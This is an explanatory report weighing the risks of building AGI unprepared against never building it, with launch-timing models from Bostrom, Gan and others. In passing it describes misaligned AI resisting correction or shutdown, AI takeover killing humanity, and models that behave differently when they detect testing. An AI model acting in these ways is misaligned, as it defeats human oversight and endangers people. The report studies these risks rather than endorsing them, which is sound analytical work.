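# Is reaching artificial general intelligence unprepared worse than never reaching it? The argument, and the dangers of imperfect AI already in use

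## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several large companies are trying to build it, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to make it safe. People who study the problem disagree about whether it would be worse to build AGI before anyone can make it safe or never to build it. Some think that building it too early could lead to human extinction. Others argue that never building it would also be a catastrophe, though a slower one, because people would go without cures, wealth and protection that they may have no other way of getting.

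People often make a second claim in this dispute, that AI well short of AGI already does serious harm because people use it with too little care. Part of that problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the claim is right, a future without AGI would still have dangerous AI.

### What AGI means

The definition above is one of several. By the loosest, AGI arrived years ago, so it is too late to argue about whether to build it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser attributes much of the confusion to people treating generality and level of intelligence as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models, programs that learn by predicting text, were general even though they were barely articulate.

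Researchers define AGI at different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would work alone for days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies. The skilled-worker standard falls somewhere between the median human and the Nobel laureate.

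Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Much of what people hope for or fear from AGI would come from superintelligence. People conflate the two because an AGI could do AI research, producing better AI that would do the research faster. No one knows how far that loop would go before it hit limits.

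Partial AI is useful but too unreliable or too limited in scope to count as AGI. Its abilities are typically uneven, or "jagged". When Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

In December 2026 AI is still jagged, though at a much higher level. In October an OpenAI system produced a machine-checked proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computing, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Genewein and colleagues point to an AI-built proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can blow up in finite time, and to a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released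 in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports these scores and examines statements by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA ("AGI has arrived") and Greg Brockman of OpenAI ("I do think we're there"). Neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. By the skilled-worker standard these systems are still partial AI, though the gap is now small enough for reasonable people to argue about it.

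### What an unprepared arrival could do

Reaching AGI unprepared means building it before its developers can make it safe and show that it is, or before institutions can handle its effects.

The technical one concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives three reasons why it is hard to vouch for a system. New capabilities sometimes appear without warning, researchers understand little of what goes on inside the models, and test results do not reliably predict behaviour in use. The last problem is worse now that some models can tell a test from real use.

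Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, takes a fairly mild view of how misaligned AI is today. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) gives his impression that current models fail in ways related to the task. A model follows the letter of an instruction but misses its spirit, or finishes the job by breaking a rule that any user would have wanted kept. In his view, models do not pretend to do the job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, though he does not rule out that more capable systems will behave worse.

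The institutional shortfall is in companies and governments. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold safety-relevant information, competition rewards speed, and governments build expertise slowly. Barak adds that laws meant to restrain governments were not written with AI's capacity for mass surveillance in mind, and that in the United States the legislature and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. Solving alignment would not fix any of this, and a perfectly obedient AGI could help a small group seize a country because it would follow their orders.

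Four hazards come up again and again:

- Loss of control would come about if training left a very capable system with goals its makers did not intend, and the system could then resist every attempt to correct it or shut it down.
- Misuse needs no flaw in the AI, only a person or group that gets its help to build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems.
- Concentration of power would follow if a few people could replace officials, soldiers and police with AI, since machines need not leak, resign or refuse the way people sometimes do.
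- Economic disruption would happen if AI took over paid work faster than workers could find other work or governments could support them.

Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Economists are divided. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early data, only signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some occupations exposed to AI.

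The hazards differ greatly in severity. Mass unemployment is terrible, but a society can recover from it. It cannot recover from extinction, and a dictatorship with loyal machines might last a very long time. So the case that an unprepared arrival is worse than no arrival rests mainly on loss of control, extreme misuse, and an irreversible seizure of power. The milder hazards may still matter by contributing to the others. Barak guesses that if AGI goes badly, it will be through a combination of job losses, a frightening attack, panicked regulation and an arms race, each making the others worse, somewhat as Europe slid into the First World War.

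### Late, forbidden or impossible

"Failing to reach AGI" can mean a delay, a lasting ban or a technical failure, and an argument that switches between these meanings is flawed.

If AGI is delayed, it still comes, but the cures, the economic growth and the help against other dangers come late. People who die in the meantime miss them, which is a large loss. About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), or some 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, a good share of the people who die during each year of delay could have been saved. But humanity as a whole loses nothing permanently, provided that no other disaster strikes first.

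A lasting ban would lose the same things permanently. People would have to find the cures at the pace of human research, with whatever AI the ban allowed. Growth would continue without the acceleration that AGI might bring. Protection is the least obvious loss. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter engineered pathogens, so a world without it must face those threats with weaker tools. The psychologist David Mandel argues more generally that too much precaution may block the technology a civilisation needs to survive, while too little may let in the one that destroys it (Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*). How much a ban would lose also depends on its wording, since one that stopped only the training of larger models would leave today's systems running, while one that stopped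 all AI research would also give up a lot of partial AI.

Technical failure is different because nobody chooses it. Progress might hit limits in data, energy or the methods themselves. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered a slowdown or plateau before 2030 plausible, along with steady progress and sharp acceleration. If progress stalled, the world would miss whatever only AGI could have provided, but it would keep partial AI and go on making it cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Some of the growth and medical progress would therefore still arrive, and so would the harms of careless use.

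Never reaching AGI could result from a lasting ban, a technical failure, or a collapse of the whole effort, for example through a war that wrecked the chip industry. It does not include a delay, which is what most proposals to slow down aim for. Even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is partly a case for delay. They want a ban of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

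The losses from never reaching AGI should also count for less, because nobody knows that AGI would deliver the cures. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, warn that even a system far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing.

### Why both outcomes can count as catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second part of this definition puts never reaching AGI on the same scale as AGI killing everyone. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom divided such catastrophes into four classes, defined in terms of technological maturity. He uses that term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is physically feasible.

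1. Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because it levels off or because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
3. Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is bad and beyond repair.
4. Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them.

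Reaching AGI unprepared could fall into the first class if AI kills everyone, or into the third if a misaligned system or a permanent tyranny ends up running an advanced civilisation. Never reaching AGI could fall into the second.

A world without AGI stagnates in Bostrom's sense only if people cannot reach technological maturity by slower means, and nobody has shown that they can't. Mandel observes that the Sun will become a red giant in five or six billion years, so long-term survival does require technology that does not yet exist. But human researchers would have billions of years to develop it without AGI. Stagnation and extinction also need not be equally bad just because they share a label. Unlike an extinct civilisation, one that levelled off could still contain good lives for as long as it lasted.

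### What the answer depends on

Launching AGI carries a transition risk, a one-off chance of causing a catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*; Bostrom had earlier called it step risk. Not launching leaves background risk in place, the danger that accumulates each year without AGI. This is mostly ordinary death for an individual, and for humanity it includes pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that could end or cripple civilisation. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery, where the patient may die during the operation but without it will die of the disease at some unpredictable time. Critics of AGI development prefer to compare it to Russian roulette, where declining to play carries no risk.

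Which background risk matters more depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of how it affects people who exist now, so their deaths from disease and old age weigh heavily. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count too, and humanity's survival outweighs almost everything else. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines the question only from the person-affecting view, and he cautions in the online post that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other important factors.

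Under either view, the answer depends on four things: the size of the transition risk, how fast waiting lowers it, how much harm waiting does, and whether a halt, once begun, would end. Suppose, for illustration, that launching today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would halve it. Waiting would then save, on average, 5% of about eight billion people, or 400 million lives. At the present rate, some 620 million people would die during those ten years, and a successful AGI might have saved many of them. For people alive today, the choice is close, and somewhat faster safety progress would favor waiting. The five-point gain in the chance of survival far outweighs the harm of a ten-year delay once future generations are also counted.

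The halt might also never end. Launching at once gives a 90% chance of safe AGI, while waiting gives 95% if the launch eventually happens. Once the chance of a permanent halt passes about 5%, waiting makes safe AGI less likely overall, though it still makes death by AI less likely. Whether waiting is still the better choice then depends on how much worse extinction is than a long human future without AGI.

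## What the arguments say when future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) explains why a delay matters far less than extinction once future generations count, although the paper opens with what looks like an argument for hurrying.

### From lives per second to a rule about risk

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which contains about 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that an advanced civilisation could use each star's resources to run 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. A civilisation that ran human minds on computers could therefore sustain about 10³⁸ of them at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). If each life lasts a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹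 lives.

Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his second estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, or 10²³ in all. The loss is then more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom puts reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner, even though, by these numbers alone, hardly any good deed would seem to do as much good as bringing settlement forward by a second. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of a billion years is ten million years, so he concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worth it if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

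Bostrom's conclusion assumes that future lives are worth living, that each counts just as much however many others there are, and that lives don't count for much less because they come later. He says the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but not with a constant rate. At 1% a year, a ten-year delay loses about 9.5% of the future's value, as much as a 9.5-percentage-point increase in extinction risk would. On the person-affecting view, however, Bostrom's 2026 model often favours launching at high risk.

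Some supporters of fast AI development argue that humanity loses another galaxy with every year of delay. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reply that extinction could mean losing the cosmos, so anyone who cares about galaxies should slow down. They want existential risk reduced to a negligible level first, and suggest less than 0.001% per century. Bostrom's arithmetic implies their reply but not their target, because something else might kill everyone while developers are still working towards it.

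### When to stop waiting

In a simple model for balancing the two dangers, only the chance of reaching a safe future with AGI matters. Humanity faces a yearly background risk *d*, and launching AGI carries a transition risk *P*, the chance that the launch goes badly and ends humanity. Safety research reduces *P* at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch goes well, the aligned AGI removes the remaining dangers.

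Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch. The chance of managing both, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

*W* = e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *P*)

Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk by *rP* a year. It also exposes the prize, which has a 1 − *P* chance of arriving, to another year of background risk, at a cost of *d*(1 − *P*). Waiting pays as long as the first quantity is the larger. Setting them equal and solving for *P* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

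*P* = *d* / (*d* + *r*)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the transition risk is 20% today, and safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year (a continuous rate of about 10.5%), the launch point is a transition risk of about 0.9%. Reaching it takes about 29 years, during which other catastrophes have roughly a 3% chance of striking. Humanity then has about a 96% chance of success, compared with 80% if it launches today.

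The 0.001% standard proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues does worse than this. If it is read as a limit on the risk from the launch itself, meeting it would take 94 years, and the chance of success would be only 91%. The extra 65 years of exposure would do more harm than the small remaining AI risk.

Changing the background risk, with everything else the same, moves the answer a long way:

| Background risk per year | Launch when transition risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success |
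|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |
| 3% | already low enough at 20% | none | 80% |

These are the best policies for humanity as a whole. A government that fears conquest or nuclear attack may put the danger to itself at 1% a year even when the danger to humanity is 0.1%. It would then launch at a risk of 8.7%, about nine times the level that is best for everyone.

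Today's transition risk does not appear in the formula for the launch point, and it affects the wait less than one might expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with median risks of 5 to 10%, and a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk. With a background risk of 0.1%, someone who puts today's risk at 5% should wait about 16 years before launching, and someone who puts it at 75% should wait about 42.

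The rate of safety progress is a bigger problem because nobody has measured it. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, the best plan would be to wait 79 years and then launch at a risk of 9%. If it cut the risk by less than about 0.4% a year, waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the exposure, and it would be best to launch immediately at the full 20% risk. In this model, a pause without any safety progress would only do harm.

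Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a more detailed model of the same trade-off. In his main scenario, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, which compounds to about 64% a year. At that rate, the 29-year wait would shrink to about five years. But he chose 8.3% so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a result he took from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The rate therefore reflects opinion about how much a pause would help, and Gan says his numbers are not estimates.

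He also includes a danger that the simple model leaves out, which is that existing AI can still cause a catastrophe while its successors are on hold. In his scenario this matters little if the pause comes early, because the models at that stage carry only about a 1.8% chance of catastrophe over the year. The same pause would be more dangerous if it began later, with more capable models already running.

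### How dangerous the wait is

Estimates of the background risk often come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. About ten percentage points of that came from unaligned AI and three from engineered pandemics, according to Fodor (2020), a critic of the estimates. Ord, a philosopher, told readers not to treat these personal judgements as objective or precise, and meant them only to show "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

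Without AI, the remaining risk is about 7% a century. Spread evenly, that is a little over 0.07% a year, close to the 0.1% in the worked example.

Familiar dangers account for very little of the existential risk. Ord put the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds up these kinds of dangers and gets 0.003% a year. He guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point, which is about 300 times the yearly risk from the familiar dangers. He concludes that if humanity faced no other threats, it could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence without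 adding much risk.

Most of the remaining danger comes from other new technologies, chiefly engineered pathogens and things nobody has foreseen. McAleese puts the risk from these at about 8% a century, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI. The best argument for haste in his paper is that these dangers are unlikely to arrive evenly over time. If a cheap way to make a civilisation-ending pathogen were ten years off, an aligned superintelligence in nine years could prevent a catastrophe, while one in twenty years might come too late. But hurrying would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel the gain. He would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that AI could be delayed without leaving humanity more exposed.

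Recent changes in climate and nuclear risk hardly matter here. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. But even a fivefold rise in his nuclear estimate would add only 0.4 percentage points to existential risk per century.

If the transition to AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, haste is better than waiting only if the background risk exceeds 2.6% a year. That rate is more than thirty times Ord's figure for non-AI risks, and it would give a civilisation about a 93% chance of destroying itself within a century. Ord's 10% estimate for AI doesn't support haste either. McAleese points out that it already allows for serious safety work over the century, so the risk of launching today would be higher than 10%.

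Moving quickly is also the better choice if AGI is already fairly safe. If the transition risk today were 1% and the background risk 0.1%, waiting would gain almost nothing, however many future generations were at stake. So someone can accept all of Bostrom's ethics and still want to press ahead, as long as they believe that developers have nearly solved the safety problem or that more time would not help them solve it.

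### Whether growth makes the future safer

The launch model holds background risk constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) dispute this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run even when it is dangerous in the short run.

Their first reason is that the total risk of catastrophe grows with the time spent in a dangerous stage of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself, and that the risk is 0.2% a year. Getting through in 50 years carries a total risk of about 10%, and getting through in 25 years about 5%. If progress stops partway, the annual risk continues indefinitely, and catastrophe becomes almost certain eventually. They suggest that a civilisation set back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but would then have to go through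 the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The second reason is that richer societies give up more consumption for safety. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and a long future more. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. In the economists' illustration, a ten-year leap forward when the risk is 0.1% a year raises humanity's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

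That is a small gain, and it comes from speeding up all technology equally. A race to AGI speeds up one especially risky technology, and much of the danger comes from the act of developing it. For such risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a much weaker result. If each risky experiment carries a fixed danger, running the experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, and in some versions of the model it increases it. A complete stop is then the safest path, as long as nothing that already exists is dangerous.

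They also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk, and say that bad enough policy could reverse the result. A commenter in an online discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, doubted that wealth would help much, because countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, and rich countries fear that too. AI companies and governments that race each other have a similar problem, since none of them can make itself safe by slowing down alone.

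Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to worry about permanent stagnation in a world that already has nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, but not a good reason to launch AGI early, because a country can keep growing while it delays that one technology.

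### If the AIs inherit the future

Some utilitarians reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that a failed launch would mean the loss of everything. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but a misaligned AI that did the same might go on to settle the galaxy. If its descendants were conscious and lived well, most of the value in Bostrom's calculation would survive without us. On this view, counting only future human lives is favouritism towards our own species. These utilitarians add that every generation already dies and leaves the world to others.

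The launch model can account for this. Let *v* be the share of the future's value that an AI civilisation would preserve after a takeover. Only the rest is lost, so the launch condition becomes (1 − *v*)*P* = *d* / (*d* + *r*). In the worked example, a *v* of 50% raises the acceptable risk from 0.9% to 1.9% and shortens the wait from 29 years to 22. A *v* of 90% shortens it to seven years. Justifying a launch today at a 20% risk would require a *v* of about 95%.

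That is a lot to expect of minds that nobody designed to have good lives. They might not be conscious, or they might be conscious and miserable, which would make *v* negative. Defenders of the objection answer that AI lives could also turn out far better than human ones, and they are right that calling the successors worthless needs an argument. But suspending judgement doesn't get *v* to 95%. Someone who thinks AI lives are equally likely to be worth as much as ours or nothing should set *v* at one half, and should still wait 22 years.

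The objection also doesn't cover the people the takeover would kill. Its supporters generally agree that the takeover would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. They say the question should then be what living people stand to gain or lose from AGI, and whether those people would accept the risk.

### Whether the future needs AGI

In the launch model, never building AGI is the worst choice available, because a constant background risk, however small, eventually leads to human extinction. Even a 99% chance of extinction from launching AGI would be worth accepting if that chance would never fall any further. Few people would act on that conclusion, and the reason to resist it is that it assumes only AGI can reduce background risk.

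The argument in *Astronomical Waste* does not depend on AGI. Bostrom writes about advanced technology and the settlement of space, and his lower estimate needs only biological people living around other stars. If human researchers took ten thousand years longer to make this possible, the delay would use up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, but humanity might not survive that long. With a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk from natural hazards is less than one in 870,000 a year, which would allow far more time, but people would have to control man-made dangers without AGI. McAleese thinks that cheap, widely available means of destruction might call for universal surveillance or much better global coordination. A world that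 could enforce a permanent ban on AGI would presumably have much of both.

Let *w* be the share of its potential that humanity could realise without AGI, and let *P* be the transition risk if AGI is launched today. If an AI takeover would destroy all of that potential, launching today realises 1 − *P* of it on average, so never building AGI is better than launching unprepared whenever *w* is greater than 1 − *P*. With a transition risk of 20%, a future without AGI would have to be more than 80% as good as one with it. With McAleese's figure of 50%, it would have to be more than half as good, and with a risk of 90%, more than a tenth as good.

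The value someone gives *w* depends heavily on whether they count simulated minds. Bostrom's two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, so for those who count simulated minds, a future of biological people alone is worth almost nothing by comparison. A permanent ban on AGI would probably have to cover simulated people too, since they could do any intellectual work that a person can. If simulated minds count, then, even a reckless launch is better than never launching unless it is practically certain to fail. Those who count only biological people can reasonably set *w* close to 1 if they think humanity could survive and spread without AGI. For them, never building it may well be the lesser evil. Under either view, a safe launch after a delay is better than both a reckless launch and no launch.

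These enormous stakes also depend on the danger eventually ending. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a paper that Harris summarises, argues that when risk is high, reducing it is less valuable than people suppose. If every century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, humanity could expect about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to six. The extra century would be a great good, but it would contain far fewer than 10³⁸ lives. The case for caution based on astronomical numbers of future lives therefore requires risk to fall close to zero and stay there. If only an aligned AGI could bring that about, giving up AGI for good would also give up the long future that caution was meant to protect.

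This may be why even Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". They call "now or never" a false dichotomy. In the meantime, they would have people pursue gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI, and preserve the brains of the dying in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Brain preservation is a long shot, as nobody has yet revived a person from a preserved brain, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone. At a transition risk of 95%, a future without AGI would be better than launching now if it held more than a twentieth of humanity's potential.

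## What models say for people alive today

A 29-year wait may be best for humanity as a whole, but many people alive now would die before it ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom calculates which launch date would be best for people alive today, counting only how long they can expect to live and how good those years would be. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The highest risk worth taking is 97% in one of Bostrom's models and about 2% in one of Jones's, mostly because they assume different benefits from AGI.

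### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes the average person will live another 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, he assumes everyone dies at once.

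Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The two sides are equal when *x* is about 97%, so by this measure any smaller risk is better than never launching.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

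Doubting that superintelligence could cure ageing lowers the tolerable risk less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing. The average is then 176 years, and the tolerable risk is still 77%. At a 1% chance of long lives, it is 25%. The possible gain is so large that it dominates the calculation even when it is unlikely, which is a reason to distrust the result.

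Launching AGI today could be better than never launching it but still worse than waiting. At a 90% risk, launching today gives people an average of 140 more years of life, compared with 40 if AGI is never launched. But if safety work were cutting the risk by 10% a year, waiting 15 years would raise the average to about 800.

### How long to wait

To find the best delay, Bostrom uses five quantities:

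- *t* is the number of years until the launch.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

After *t* years the launch risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the average person's life expectancy, measured from today, is

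*E* = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the number of years people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance of surviving the launch, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting is worthwhile for as long as *E* keeps rising. Its rate of change reaches zero when

*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)e^(−*rt*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁

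At that point, the gain from a little more safety just balances the loss from people dying while they wait. Solving for *t* gives the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

With a 50% risk today, the answer depends on the speed of safety work as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Average person's chance of reaching safe AGI |
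|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 88% |

The best wait lengthens and then shortens as the yearly reduction in risk grows. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, it is best not to wait at all. At 1% a year, for example, the first year of waiting makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, while 2.5% of people die. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. At 10% a year, the first year takes five points off the risk, and the gains remain large enough to be worth the deaths for most of a decade. At 50% a year, too little danger remains after four years to justify waiting longer.

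Very long waits require a very high risk and slow progress. At a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years, which repeats the entry beside it.)

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is about eight months, compared with 29 years when future generations count. The two rules for when to launch have almost the same form. For people alive today, the best time is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), and for humanity as a whole it is when the risk has fallen to *d* / (*d* + *r*). The waits differ mainly because an average person's yearly chance of dying (*m*₀) is 2.5%, while the example for humanity put the yearly chance of extinction (*d*) at 0.1%.

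The same difference explains why the two sides choose different analogies. Tam Hunt, Roman Yampolskiy and others compare building AGI to Russian roulette, and Bostrom corrects them by comparing it to heart surgery. His analogy is right for individuals, most clearly for the old. But humanity as a species is more like a fairly healthy patient with a small yearly risk of dying, who can wait for a better surgeon.

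Even for individuals, Bostrom's simplest timing model only slightly favors waiting eight months over launching today or waiting five years. At a 20% risk of extinction, launching today gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. Waiting eight months adds less than one year to that average, while waiting five years lowers it by about 26 years, or about 2%. The five-year wait would also cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 12%. The model therefore offers only a weak argument against a five-year pause, provided that safety work continues and the pause ends.

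### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then refines the model one change at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| What the model includes | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
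| Life after AGI is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the extra years of life would come far in the future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. If the choice is between AGI now and never, the tolerable risk therefore drops from 97% to about 44%.

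A better life after AGI is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because it also makes surviving to enjoy that life more important. With these discount and safety rates, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above 34%, however much better life might become. If the improvement in quality of life is big enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, because an impatient person doesn't want to delay the improvement.

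Bostrom bases his measure of risk aversion on estimates from health economics of how people value longer lives. It is fairly mild, making 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Someone as risk-averse as he assumes would also refuse, but would take the bet if the risk of death were 39%. Many people would surely refuse that too, and they should want longer waits than his table shows.

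An average also hides a conflict between the old and the young. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. The sick and the poor, like the old, have less to lose and often less time left. Bostrom therefore concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

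That conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. Young people would then have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem worth little mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which a successful AGI might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

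### Pausing at the last stage

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety work would speed up once researchers had a finished AGI to study, because they could test the actual system and use its abilities in their research. He therefore splits the wait into two phases, one before AGI is ready and one in which developers have it but hold it back.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is ready today. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when safety work slows down. After 1.3 years, researchers would have removed nearly half of the risk, so a 50% risk would be about 26% at launch.

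Bostrom finds that when AGI is still some years away, people alive today often do better if developers reach it sooner and then pause, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years off by default, the risk is 50%, and safety work before AGI cuts that risk by only 5% a year. The best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years to study the finished system.

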